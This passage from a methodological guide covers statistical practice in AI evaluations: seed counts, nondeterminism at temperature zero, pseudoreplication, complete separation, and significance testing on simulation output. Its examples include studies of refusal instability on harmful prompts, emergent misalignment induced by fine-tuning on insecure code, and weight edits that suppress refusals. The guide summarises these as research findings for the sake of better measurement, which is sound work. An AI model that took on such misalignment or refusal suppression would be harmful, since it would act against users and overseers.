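| Training | The starting values of new weights and the order of the training examples | Whether the training method has the effect, or only one model it produced |
| Token sampling | The wording of each response, and sometimes its label | How much one finished model varies on the same scenarios |
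| Simulated environment | Starting positions, hidden facts and chance events | Whether the result holds across the situations the simulator can generate |
| Bootstrap | Which observations enter each resample | Whether the computed interval is stable |

One seed often controls several sources of randomness, so readers learn little from a count such as "five seeds" unless they know what the seeds changed. *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (2026), which tests groups of communicating models, uses five seeds, and each one draws new tasks, a new distribution of facts and a new network or game. Choi and colleagues tested their jailbreak filter with three seeds, all on the same 320 prompts.

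An experiment can give each source of randomness its own seed. *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (2025), which puts statistical bounds on how AI agents choose tools, starts each run from a master seed. The software uses it to derive seeds for the user requests, their paraphrases and each model call. Five master seeds with 200 trials each give 1,000 trials, which the study pools into one Clopper–Pearson interval. Pooling is reasonable because each master seed draws its own requests, but it would be wrong if all five reused the same 200.

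### Why temperature zero may not give the same answer twice

Temperature controls how random a model's choice of tokens is. Repeated runs often give different text even at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most probable token and the sampling seed should not matter. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A server usually processes many requests together in a batch, and the make-up of the batch can alter the order of the additions. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny change decides which one the model picks, and all the later text depends on that choice. *Social Networks of LLM Agents* notes that identical output in bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, requires processing one prompt at a time.

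Customers of a hosted model can't control the batch. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) reports that its provider offered no working seed, and that an agent given the same request at temperature zero took different sequences of actions. The provider also gave no fixed version number for the model, so the study couldn't rule out that the model had changed between sets of runs made at least a day apart. An experimenter can guard against such changes by alternating the conditions. If all the baseline responses come from Monday and all the warning responses from Tuesday, an unannounced update on Monday night will look like an effect of the warning.

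*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) measured how much scores vary between identical runs. It tested six configurations with two kinds of agent software, ten runs each, totaling 60,000 attempts at tasks. With one kind of software and a temperature of 1, the model DeepSWE-preview solved between 28.8% and 32.4% of its tasks in each run. A developer who tested once before and once after a change that had no effect could have reported a gain of 3.6 percentage points.

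Setting the temperature to zero did not remove the variation between runs. For Qwen3-32B, the spread was 0.7% at a temperature of 0.6 and 1.2% at zero. If those figures are standard deviations from ten runs each, the increase has a p-value of about 0.12, which is weak evidence that temperature zero makes results less stable.

### When ten runs are worth about one

Repeated runs are sometimes identical or nearly so. In *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (2026), three runs of one condition at temperature zero gave exactly the same responses, so they contain no more information than one run. *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (2025) had models set an auction's reserve price (the lowest the seller will accept) and decide how much stock to order. It ran every configuration three times, found correlations above 0.99 between the runs, and reported only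 the first.

Ten responses to the same scenario give as much information as 1.8 independent ones if their correlation is 0.5, 1.1 if it is 0.9 and 1.01 if it is 0.99, according to the design-effect formula. An analyst who treats ten nearly identical runs as independent gets a standard error about a third of the correct size. Low variation also inflates Cohen's d, as *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (2025) points out.

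*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) proposes blockchain contracts to govern economies of AI agents, and its experimental plan includes a check for near-identical runs. Ruan and Zhang would make ten runs at a temperature of 0.1, calculate an effective number of samples, and repeat the runs at 0.3 if the median was below 3. The idea is sound, but they apply the check to yes-or-no outcomes, for which the effective number as they define it can't exceed 2, so the runs would always have to be repeated. They had not yet run the experiments and may still correct this.

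Runs can agree even when they are independent. If a model has a 1% chance of a harmful response to some scenario, ten independent responses will all be harmless about 90% of the time. Raising the temperature to get more varied responses changes the system under test, so a harm rate measured at 0.3 may not apply to a product that runs at 0.1. Adding new scenarios is usually better, since it provides more information without changing the system.

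Agents that interact within a simulation may not be independent observations. *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* therefore divides its sample size by 1 + 7 × the intraclass correlation, the design effect for groups of eight. If the agents in a group influence one another strongly, the simulation counts as little more than one observation.

### Refusals that change from run to run

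Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave four small open models 876 harmful prompts. Each model answered every prompt 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Depending on the model, between 18.4% and 27.7% of prompts got more than one label across the 20 responses.

A change from refusal to partial help is enough for a prompt to count, so Larsen's abstract goes too far in describing these as prompts that the model refuses in some configurations and complies with in others. The figure also depends on the judge. For Llama 3.1 8B, 32% of prompts changed label when Llama 3.1 70B was the judge and 27.3% when Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled the same responses. The least stable prompts were mostly requests for song lyrics or passages from books, not the more dangerous requests.

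Temperature explains part of the instability. For Llama 3.1 8B, 9.5% of prompts changed label across the five seeds at temperature 0, compared with 19.6% at temperature 1. Larsen suggests that the changes at temperature 0 may come from rounding differences in the hardware. An inconsistent judge could also have contributed.

The share of prompts that change label rises with the number of responses sampled per prompt. A prompt with a 5% chance of a non-refusal on each response has a 23% chance of changing label within five responses and a 64% chance within 20. Such shares are therefore comparable only between studies that sampled the same number of responses per prompt.

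Larsen also found that a single response matched the majority label of the 20 in 92.4% of cases. The figure was 95.0% with three responses and 97.8% with ten. Larsen recommends at least three responses per prompt, which is good advice for anyone who needs to know which prompts a model refuses. It matters less for estimating an overall refusal rate, because errors on individual prompts partly cancel. With one response to each of 876 prompts and a refusal rate of 83%, the standard error is only 1.3 percentage points.

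### Retraining with another seed

Emergent misalignment is the finding that training a model on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, can make it misbehave on unrelated questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, tested how reliably this happens. They trained one copy of each of 12 open models on insecure code and another on secure code, then repeated the training with a second seed for 11 of them. Each copy completed 240 sentences three times, and a judge scored the 720 completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. The effect is the secure copy's average score minus the insecure copy's, so a positive number means insecure code made the model less aligned.

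| Model | Seed 100 | Seed 200 | Schreiber and Goldstein's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +3.06 (p < 0.001) | +4.42 (p < 0.001) | Consistent effect |
| Llama-3.1-70B | +0.99 (p = 0.051) | +2.06 (p < 0.001) | Inconsistent |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | +1.34 (p = 0.205) | +2.29 (p = 0.010) | Inconsistent |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | +0.34 (p = 0.192) | +1.00 (p < 0.001) | Inconsistent |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | +0.33 (p = 0.057) | −0.37 (p = 0.038) | No effect |

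The study would have found emergent misalignment in two of 12 models with only seed 100, and in five of 11 with only seed 200. With only seed 200, it would also have found that insecure code made Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct significantly better aligned.

These p-values come from tests on the 720 completions per copy. They account for variation between completions but not between training runs, so each one applies to a particular pair of trained copies. For Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, dividing each effect by the z that corresponds to its p-value gives standard errors of about 0.17 and 0.18. The two effects differ by 0.70 with a standard error of 0.25, so z is 2.8 and the p-value is 0.005. Variation between completions is therefore unlikely to explain the reversal, although a Bonferroni correction for choosing among 11 models raises the p-value to about 0.05.

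DeepSeek-V3.1-Base is labelled inconsistent because its effect is significant with one seed and not the other, but the two effects differ by only 0.95, with a standard error of about 1.4. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-30B-Base have the same label, and their effects don't differ significantly between seeds either, assuming similar standard errors for both seeds. For these three models, the label mostly reflects which side of the 5% threshold each estimate fell on. Averaging the effects across seeds would be more informative than counting how many were significant.

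Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, found much smaller variation between training runs. They edited models' weights to suppress refusals, then trained the models further to see whether refusals came back. In one condition, they did this further training with a reward model five times, starting each run from the same edited Qwen3-14B. The final refusal rates were 13, 14, 15, 15 and 16%, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points.

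All five models answered the same 100 harmful prompts at temperature zero. The t-interval from the five runs for the average refusal rate on those prompts is 13.2 to 16.0%. Glass and colleagues bootstrapped over prompts for the single run in their main results and got an interval of 8 to 21%. If each model had answered its own random 100 prompts, the choice of prompts alone would have given the refusal rates a standard deviation of at least 3.5 points. The close agreement between the five models on the same prompts is therefore no evidence about the refusal rate on new prompts.

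Glass and colleagues conclude that variation between runs is small relative to their effects. Their evidence supports this well for the condition they repeated, in which further training barely changed the refusal rate. The conclusion is less certain for the condition where training on example answers brought the refusal rate back up to between 45 and 86%, depending on the model. Five runs also give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. Their estimate is 1.1 points, but its 95% interval, assuming a normal distribution, extends up to 3.3.

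### The lesson from reinforcement learning

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, ran into this problem earlier. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson and colleagues (2018) ran one algorithm ten times, changing only the random seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group, and the two learning curves looked as though they came from different algorithms.

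*How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas et al., 2018) treats the number of seeds as a question of statistical power, like any other sample size, and warns that bootstrap tests give too many false positives when there are few seeds. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal et al., 2021) deals with benchmarks where more than a few runs per task would take too much compute. It recommends bootstrap intervals that resample the runs within each task, and the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the scores. These intervals work better than a bootstrap on one task because three runs on each of 26 games provide 78 runs in all. The bootstrap doesn't resample the games, so the intervals don't cover new ones.

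### What a few seeds allow

Rank tests have a smallest possible p-value, which can be above 0.05 when there are few seeds. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, for example, compares two conditions that share seeds. With five seeds, if the conditions are equally good, each of the five differences is equally likely to be positive or negative, so there are 2⁵ = 32 equally likely patterns of signs. The two most extreme are all positive and all negative, so the two-sided p-value can't be below 2/32 = 0.0625. Mahmood, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models on data from sensors in people's homes using five seeds, and they report this minimum in *Longer Records, Broader Invariance*.

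The Mann–Whitney test compares two separate groups. Ten runs can be divided into two groups of five in 252 ways, and in two of these every run in one group scores higher than every run in the other. The smallest possible two-sided p-value with five runs per group is therefore 2/252 = 0.0079.

| Seeds per condition | Smallest Wilcoxon p-value (shared seeds) | Smallest Mann–Whitney p-value (separate seeds) | t multiplier for shared seeds | Width of percentile bootstrap relative to t-interval |
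|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 4.30 | 37% |
| 5 | 0.0625 | 0.0079 | 2.78 | 63% |
| 6 | 0.031 | 0.0022 | 2.57 | 70% |
| 10 | 0.0020 | 0.00001 | 2.26 | 82% |

With five seeds, the smallest p-value the Wilcoxon test can give is 0.0625, so getting that value isn't evidence that the effect is weak. An experimenter who plans to use this test should run at least six seeds. A t-test has no such minimum, but it assumes that results from different seeds are roughly normally distributed, and five values are too few to confirm that.

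Suppose the developer in the invented experiment trains five pairs of models, with and without the safety training, and tests all ten on the same 100 scenarios. The harmful rate falls by 8, 9, 14, 14 and 15 points. The average is 12, and the standard deviation is 3.24. For S seeds, the t-interval is

mean ± t × (standard deviation / √S),

or 12 ± 2.78 × 3.24/√5, which extends from 8.0 to 16.0 points. The percentile bootstrap gives 9.4 to 14.4, only 62% as wide. The bootstrap's two small-sample defects, a multiplier of about 1.96 instead of 2.78 and a spread that is √(4/5) of what it should be, together predict 63%.

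With two seeds, the t multiplier is 12.7, which makes the interval almost useless. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the two effects of 3.06 and 4.42 give an interval from −4.9 to 12.4 on a ten-point scale. Pooling the variation between seeds across models narrows the interval. Across Schreiber and Goldstein's 11 models with two seeds, the pooled standard deviation is 0.53 and the multiplier falls to 2.20, so the interval for DeepSeek-V3.1 becomes 2.9 to 4.6. This assumes that all the models vary equally between runs, which is doubtful because DeepSeek-V3.1's two results are further apart than is typical.

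### Resampling seeds and scenarios together

An interval over seeds applies to the scenarios in the test, and an interval over scenarios applies to the models already trained. A claim that a training method will reduce harm in new conversations needs both. When every model answers every scenario, the bootstrap works like this:

1. Draw five seeds with replacement, keeping the two models from each seed together.
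2. Draw 100 scenarios with replacement, and use the same list for every seed.
3. Compute the difference from all responses in these combinations, counting repeated seeds and scenarios each time.
4. Repeat 10,000 times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles.

Mahmood and colleagues resampled both the seeds and the people or households in their data. For one comparison, resampling only the people or households gave an interval from 0.0004 to 0.0075. Resampling the seeds as well gave a wider interval, from −0.0031 to 0.0128, which includes zero, so the effect was no longer clearly positive.

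This bootstrap still understates the variation between seeds when there are only five. It also counts the noise in individual responses about three times, because that noise affects the averages for seeds, the averages for scenarios and each combination of the two. When responses are plentiful the second problem is minor. An analyst can avoid both by estimating the parts separately:

Var(difference) = V_seed/S + V_scenario/k + V_response/(Skm).

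S is the number of seeds, k the number of scenarios and m the number of responses to each scenario from each model. In the example, the variance between the five results is 10.5 squared points, of which about 1.8 comes from response noise, leaving 8.7 for V_seed. Taking V_scenario and V_response from the prompt experiment (630 and 1,790 squared points), the variance is

8.7/5 + 630/100 + 1,790/5,000 = 8.4,

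so the standard error is 2.9 points and the interval is about 6 to 18. The formula leaves out the possibility that retraining changes which scenarios cause trouble. If it does, there is a further term, which also shrinks as either seeds or scenarios increase.

### Sharing seeds between conditions

Using the same seeds in both conditions can make a comparison more precise, for the same reason as using the same scenarios. If both conditions vary equally between seeds and their results have a correlation of ρ, pairing runs by seed multiplies the standard error of the difference by √(1 − ρ).

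Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, tested paired seeds on a simulated economy with 100 households and a government that learns its own tax policy. In only one of two versions, the government could pay a universal basic income. Both versions ran with the same 22 seeds, and the correlations between them ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. When the government aimed for both high output and low inequality, the basic income lowered the Gini coefficient of wealth, a measure of inequality from 0 to 1, by 0.039. The paired interval for the change was −0.052 to −0.027. Treating the same 44 runs as independent gave an interval of −0.097 to 0.018, which includes zero.

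Sharma's explanation is that each seed leads training towards one of a few kinds of tax policy, and adding the basic income changes that policy only slightly. For the same seed, the median distance between the policies learned with and without the basic income was usually under 15% of the variation across seeds when measured by average output, but 50 to 70% when measured by wealth inequality. The evidence for the explanation is therefore stronger for output than for inequality, and it comes from only one simulator.

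Shared seeds help only if the same seed produces the same random draws in both conditions. They do nothing on a hosted model that ignores the seed. They can also fail when a program draws all its random numbers from one stream. If the warning makes a model write one extra sentence, every later draw shifts, and a simulated customer who was patient in the baseline condition may be impatient in the warning condition. Giving the environment its own seed prevents this. *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* uses a separate seed for each source of randomness. When the seed controls only token sampling and the prompts differ, the correlation between results in the two conditions may be close to zero.

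With few seeds, pairing widens the interval on average when the correlation ρ is zero, although it leaves the variance unchanged. Sharma's claim that pairing does no harm in this case is therefore true only of the variance. The t multiplier is 2.78 for five pairs, compared with 2.31 for two independent groups of five. Pairing therefore narrows the interval on average only if ρ is above about 0.31 with five seeds, or 0.58 with three.

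### Choosing seeds in advance and reporting all of them

There is no reason to prefer one seed over another in advance, so a simple rule such as using seeds 1 to 5 is enough. The experimenter should fix the list and the number of runs before seeing any results. If an intervention has no effect and someone tests five seeds separately at the 5% level, there is a 23% chance that at least one result will be significant. Reporting only the best seed also exaggerates real effects, because the highest of five normally distributed results is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. In the example with five trained pairs, the best seed would give 15 points instead of 12. Adding seeds until the result becomes significant also raises the false-alarm rate, unless the test accounts for repeated checks.

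*Social Networks of LLM Agents* and *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* both list their seeds. This lets other researchers rerun the code, but readers also need the result for each seed. Schreiber and Goldstein's table shows that Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct moved in opposite directions across seeds, which an average of −0.02 would have hidden. Papers should also report crashed or abandoned runs and explain why they were excluded, since the intervention may have caused a training run to collapse.

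A developer can reasonably train five models and release the safest, but should test that model again on new scenarios before reporting its harm rate.

### Dividing a budget between seeds and scenarios

If a condition involves no training, the main choice is between more scenarios and more responses to each one. When each seed requires a new training run, the experimenter also has to decide how many runs to buy. Ignoring response noise, the most precise division for a fixed budget satisfies

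S/k = √( (V_seed / V_scenario) × (cost of a scenario / cost of a seed) ).

Suppose training a pair of models costs $200, a scenario costs $10 and the budget is $3,000. With the variances from the example, the choices include:

| Training pairs | Scenarios | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 280 | 3.3 points |
| 2 | 260 | 2.6 points |
| 5 | 200 | 2.2 points |
| 10 | 100 | 2.7 points |

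Five pairs are close to the best choice. A developer who trains only one pair gets a larger standard error and can't measure most of it, because the 280 scenarios contain no information about how a second training run would differ. If training a pair costs $2,000 and the budget is $6,000, the formula gives about two pairs. That is too few to estimate V_seed from the experiment, so the developer needs an estimate from earlier runs or smaller models. Without one, the developer should limit the claim to the models they trained.

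## What very large test statistics and effect sizes mean

The test statistic for Cohen's h is z = h√(n/2), where n is the number of independent responses per condition, so unless h is exactly zero, z grows without limit as n increases. For an h of 0.1, such as a fall from 30% to 25.5%, z is 0.7 when n is 100, 2.2 when n is 1,000, 10 when n is 20,000 and 50 when n is 500,000.

A z of 50 corresponds to a p-value of about 10⁻⁵⁴⁵. Most software can't store a positive number below about 5 × 10⁻³²⁴, so it prints zero for any z above about 38. If the assumptions behind the standard error are right, a p-value this small means that the estimate is extremely precise, but not that a fall from 30% to 25.5% matters. If the result is misleading, a bug in the scoring code or a mistake about independence is a much more likely reason than chance.

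A very large statistic can have several causes, sometimes more than one at once:

| Cause | Check |
|---|---|
| A large real effect | Draw 50 responses at random from each condition and see whether the difference is still obvious |
| A trivial effect with very many runs | Compare the raw difference with the smallest one that would matter |
| Pseudoreplication | Average the results within each independent unit and test those averages |
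| Almost no variation between seeds | Look up the standard deviation between seeds and list what the seeds changed |
| An outcome that the intervention fixes by construction | Read the equations, prompts and scoring rule, then switch off the link and rerun |
| A scoring or parsing fault | Count unreadable responses in each condition and read a sample by hand |
| Complete separation in logistic regression | Look for a condition with no harmful or no harmless responses |

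A large real effect needs little data to produce a large test statistic. If a warning lowered the harmful rate from 95% to 5%, 100 independent responses per condition would give a z of 16.

### Pseudoreplication

The term comes from ecology. Hurlbert (1984), in *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments*, used it for tests of a treatment's effect when the experimenter hasn't repeated the treatment or the repeats aren't independent. In one of his examples, a researcher tests whether maple leaves rot at different speeds in 1 metre and 10 metres of water by putting eight bags of leaves at a single spot at each depth. A test on the 16 bags can show that the two spots differ, but not that the depths do, because two spots at the same depth might differ just as much.

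Hurlbert examined 176 field experiments and found pseudoreplication in 27% of them, or 48% of those that used statistical tests. It was most common where treatments are difficult to repeat. Half of the experiments on small mammals had the problem, compared with 10% of those on freshwater plankton. Training runs and large simulations are also expensive to repeat, so researchers face the same temptation to count something that is easier to repeat.

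Hurlbert objected to the test, not to running an experiment once. When the treatment covers a whole lake, an unrepeated experiment may be the only option, and its results can still be informative. Twenty years later, in a reply to a critic, he added that valid tests exist for some experiments without repeated treatments.

In the invented experiment, suppose the experimenter collected 1,000 responses per scenario instead of ten and the rates stayed at 30% and 18%. The naive z would rise from 6.35 to 63.5. The z from the clustered and paired analysis would rise only from 4.23 to 4.8. Collecting even more responses would barely increase it further, because there are still only 100 scenarios.

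### Scoring faults and effects built into the score

Suppose the warning leads the model to begin most replies with a sentence about the rules, but the scoring script can only parse replies that start with the name of an action. The script fails to parse 900 of the 1,000 replies in the warning condition and counts them as harmless. Of the 100 it can parse, 30 are harmful, the same share as at baseline. The reported harmful rate still falls from 30% to 3%, with a naive z of 17.5. Counting the unparsed replies in each condition would reveal the error.

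An intervention can also guarantee a result through the scoring rule. If a warning tells the model to end every refusal with a set phrase, and the script identifies refusals by that phrase, the measured refusal rate will jump even if the model refuses no more often than before. Scoring both conditions by a rule that doesn't depend on the intervention's wording avoids this problem.

### Complete separation

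Logistic regression can have the opposite problem, an enormous effect with a tiny test statistic. Its usual test, the Wald test, divides the estimated log odds ratio by its standard error. In the table, the baseline stays at 300 harmful responses in 1,000 while the count in the warning condition falls. The table also shows the likelihood-ratio test, which measures how much adding the condition improves the model's fit to the data. The square root of that statistic is on the same scale as z.

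| Harmful responses with the warning | Log odds ratio | Size of Wald z | Square root of likelihood-ratio statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 of 1,000 | −0.67 | 6.2 | 6.3 |
| 50 of 1,000 | −2.10 | 13.0 | 15.4 |
| 10 of 1,000 | −3.75 | 11.5 | 19.8 |
| 1 of 1,000 | −6.06 | 6.0 | 21.4 |
| 0 of 1,000 | minus infinity | undefined | 21.7 |

A warning that prevents nearly all the harm has a lower Wald z than one that prevents 40% of it. This is because the standard error of a log odds ratio depends mainly on the smallest count, and as that count approaches zero, the standard error grows faster than the estimate. Walter Hauck and Allan Donner described this in 1977.

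When there are no harmful responses, no finite estimate fits best. This is called separation, and it is complete when the predictors divide harmful from harmless responses perfectly. Many programs print a coefficient of perhaps −20 with a standard error in the thousands, and therefore a z near zero, instead of stopping with an error. A reader could then see an extremely small odds ratio by looking only at the coefficient, or no effect by looking only at the p-value.

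The likelihood-ratio test still works here. If you need a finite coefficient, Firth's penalised regression gives one by pulling extreme estimates slightly towards zero. For two conditions with independent responses, it is simpler to report that the rate fell from 30% to 0%, with a Newcombe interval of 27.2 to 32.9 points for the difference.

### A simulation with effects of five to eleven standard deviations

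Very large effects are harder to interpret when the experiment is a simulation whose rules the experimenters wrote. *LLM Constitutional Multi-Agent Governance* (de Curtò and de Zarzà, 2026) is a recent example. It simulated 80 agents on a network in which a few hubs have many connections. Every ten time steps, a language model, Llama-3.3-70B, proposed a campaign to persuade the agents to cooperate. The software added variants and deliberately manipulative alternatives to make six candidates, then chose one.

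The experiment had three conditions. The unconstrained system chose the campaign with the highest expected cooperation. The naive filter removed campaigns that broke fixed rules, such as a ban on fear-based messages, and chose the most intense of the rest. The governed system applied the same rules, then weighed cooperation against the risk of manipulation. It also reduced each campaign's dose to 70% and made its effect fade faster.

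The agents themselves are equations, not language models. Each one cooperates with probability

P(cooperate) = σ( −0.25 + 2.1p + 0.85es ),

where σ is the logistic function, p is the agent's disposition to cooperate, e is its accumulated exposure to campaigns and s is its susceptibility. The simulation defines autonomy as

A = 1 − 0.18 × average of (e × s),

kept between 0 and 1. Exposure therefore raises cooperation and lowers autonomy by definition.

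De Curtò and de Zarzà compare governed and unconstrained conditions, with five seeds per condition. They report Cohen's d values of 10.7 for autonomy, 10.0 for integrity, 7.9 for fairness and 4.9 for an overall ethical score, and call these "overwhelming practical effects". The Mann–Whitney p-value for each comparison is 0.0079, the smallest possible with five runs per condition, and a Bonferroni correction for 15 tests raises it to 0.12.

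Every governed run scored higher than every unconstrained run on all four measures. With a sixth seed and the same separation, the corrected p-value would have been 0.03, so the failure to reach 0.05 is not evidence of a weak effect. A large d doesn't make up for the missing significance, because d depends on how much the seeds vary as well as on the size of the gap.

| Autonomy | Governed | Unconstrained | Gap |
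|---|---|---|---|
| One run, average of last 15 steps | 0.985 | 0.867 | 0.118 |
| Average of five seeds | 0.989 | 0.892 | 0.097 |
| Standard deviation between seeds (approximate) | 0.001 | 0.018 | |

The paper doesn't report the standard deviations between seeds, but we can estimate them from its bootstrap intervals. For five values, a 95% percentile interval is about 1.57 standard deviations wide. The published intervals for autonomy are 0.988 to 0.990 and 0.877 to 0.905, so the pooled standard deviation is about 0.013 and d is between 7 and 8. The same calculation comes close to the published values for the other three measures, so the published d of 10.7 for autonomy may be an error or the result of a different formula.

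Either figure is very large because scores barely differ between seeds. A gap of 0.118 gives a d of 10.7 if the pooled standard deviation is 0.011, 2.4 if it is 0.05 and 0.6 if it is 0.2. The seed had little room to change the result, because each run's score is an average over 80 agents and, in the run the paper describes in detail, the unconstrained system chose a fear-based campaign all ten times and the governed system chose a moral appeal all ten times. Individual agents vary more than runs do. Their susceptibility has a standard deviation of 0.18, so even if they all had the same exposure, their autonomy in the unconstrained condition would have a standard deviation of about 0.04, and d for individual agents would be at most about 4.

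The reported d is also imprecise. Its standard error is approximately √(1/5 + 1/5 + 10.7²/20) = 2.5, so the 95% interval runs from 5.8 to 15.6. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from estimating a standard deviation from five runs.

The plus-or-minus figures in the paper's main results could easily mislead readers, because they measure variation over the last 15 time steps of a single run. Treating those steps as 15 independent replicates would give a test statistic of about 55 for autonomy, whereas a t-test on the five seeds gives about 12.

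### Effects built into the equations

A reader can predict most of the autonomy gap without running the simulation many times. In the detailed run, average exposure was 0.135 with governance and 1.235 without, and average susceptibility was 0.55. Putting these numbers into the definition of autonomy gives 0.987 with governance and 0.878 without, a gap of 0.109.

Part of the gap would appear even if both systems chose the same campaigns. The governed system reduces each dose to 70% and raises the decay rate from 0.06 to 0.09. If exposure fades by a fixed proportion at each step, these two settings alone cut exposure to about 47% of its previous level (0.70 × 0.06/0.09). Autonomy in the unconstrained condition would then rise from 0.867 to about 0.94, closing 60% of the gap.

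d provides no evidence about the constant 0.18 that converts exposure into lost autonomy. If the experimenters had chosen 0.018, the gap would shrink to 0.0118, but the standard deviation would shrink by the same factor and d would stay at 10.7. They varied four other settings, including the agents' average susceptibility and the natural rate of decay, and the ethical score in the governed condition stayed between 0.718 and 0.762. They don't report varying the 0.18, the 70% dose or the extra decay, the settings that link governance to autonomy.

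The ethical score also depends on a choice of formula. It multiplies cooperation, autonomy, integrity and fairness, and in the detailed run governance scored 0.741 and the unconstrained system 0.645. If the formula cubed cooperation to give it more weight, the unconstrained system would score higher, 0.49 to 0.44.

Some of the paper's claims hold up. Under these settings, governance greatly reduces exposure, and the result does not depend on one seed. Governance also reduces cooperation, which averaged 76.1% over the five seeds with governance and 86.0% without. The benefit of going beyond the naive filter is much less certain. The ethical scores were 0.737 and 0.726, with a d of 1.0 and an approximate interval from −0.3 to 2.3.

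The results don't establish the paper's broader conclusion that such constraints are necessary when language models influence people. The loss of autonomy comes from an equation, and the fear-based campaigns came from the experimenters' stress test. Llama's own proposals were consistently factual moral appeals.

A better way to handle a built-in effect is to remove it and repeat the experiment. *The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and colleagues, 2026) simulates an economy where language-model agents use energy for every token they write and shut down when it runs out. The energy used per token rises with the square root of the model's size, so a model with 9 billion parameters uses 1.5 times as much as one with 4 billion. This rule partly guarantees that larger models will use more energy. Hansen and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with the same energy use per token for every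 model, and the larger models still used more energy than they earned. That result reflects the agents' behaviour, but it may not be an effect of size, because there were only two larger models, both from the Qwen family.

### Whether to test simulation output for significance

Ecologists have argued over this question for longer than AI researchers. In *Ecologists should not use statistical significance tests to interpret simulation model results*, White, Rassweiler and colleagues give two reasons against the practice. The number of runs determines the p-value, and runs take so little computation that a modeller can obtain almost any value. The modeller also knows that the null hypothesis is false, having programmed the conditions to differ.

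White and colleagues' main example is a model of lobsters, sea urchins and seaweed on rocky reefs. Its developers compared three formulas for how lobsters hunt, using about 24,000 simulated outcomes. The test gave an F statistic of 67.5 and a p-value below 10⁻¹⁵. With so many observations, an F of that size means that the choice of formula explained only about 0.6% of the variance. The developers ignored the test, inspected the results by eye and concluded that the formula made little difference. White and colleagues agree with ignoring the p-value but say that the developers should have decided in advance how large a difference would matter ecologically, then measured the actual difference.

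They accept analysis of variance as a way to show which setting contributes most to the variation, provided that the modeller ignores the p-values. They also accept significance tests when a simulation imitates data collection, for example to find out how many field samples a study would need. In *Simulation Experiments and Significance Tests*, Troitzsch also gives effect sizes priority over tests, and adds that the distribution of outcomes often matters more than a difference in means because outcomes are frequently not normally distributed.

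White and colleagues' remedy may not go far enough. In *Inferential Statistics and Simulation Generated Samples*, Hofmann, Meyer-Nieberg and Uhlig (2018) point out that effect sizes and confidence intervals from a simulation can mislead as badly as p-values. They imagine a barber who watches a second barber work for one trial day, builds a simulation from that day's data and runs it 1,000 times. The test shows with a p-value of 0.001 that expanding the shop will be profitable, and a confidence interval would be just as convincing. If the trial day was unusual, both are wrong, because the 1,000 runs contain no more information about customers than the one day did.

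In another demonstration, they draw two samples of 50 from the same normal distribution and fit a model to each. The fitted averages differ by chance, typically by about 0.2 standard deviations. With 500 simulated values from each model, a difference of that size gives a z of about 3.2, so the test shows a clear difference between two models of the same process.

Secchi and Seri (2016), in *Controlling for false negatives in agent-based models*, raise the opposite concern. They reviewed 69 articles that used simulated agents, mostly in management research, and found that most of those whose power they could calculate had too few runs to detect the effects they sought. Some detailed models run so slowly that replication takes a lot of time. They recommend 95% power at the 1% significance level, which by the standard formula takes about 36/d² runs per condition, or 143 for a d of 0.5.

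Simulations with language models are closer to the expensive kind, since each run can require thousands of paid model calls. Many studies make only five runs, so White and colleagues' point about unlimited replication applies less here. Their objection to testing a known effect still applies to the autonomy gap in the governance simulation, but less to the comparison of ethical scores between the governed system and the naive filter. Governance lowers cooperation while raising autonomy, so nobody could be sure of the net result before running the simulation.

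Hofmann and colleagues' argument depends on what the simulation is meant to represent. If it is meant to show how language-model agents behave, each run is a new observation of the system under study. If the agents stand in for people, more runs give better estimates of what the simulator does but no new evidence about people.

### Prompts, models and languages

Even for questions about the agents themselves, precise results from one set-up may not hold in another. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* with a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Their prompt described a strategic player who wants the highest payoff, and they wrote this description as a paragraph, a bulleted list and a table.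 Changing only the format shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by up to 76 percentage points. The format change that produced the 76-point shift moved another model's rate by 1 point.

They made 30 runs per condition and correctly treated each run as one observation. Because a cooperation rate lies between 0 and 100%, the 95% interval for a difference between two groups of 30 runs extends at most about 26 points on either side. A reader could not have anticipated a 76-point shift from any interval computed within one format.

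Ye and colleagues propose a checklist, TRAILS, for varying the design of the agents, their interactions and the overall system. The amount of checking should depend on the claim. A simulation that only suggests hypotheses needs a modest check that the result doesn't depend on one prompt, seed or model. Causal claims need more checking, and policy advice needs the most. This is sensible because nobody can test every wording. An experimenter with a fixed budget will often learn more from 10 runs in each of three formats than from 30 runs in one.

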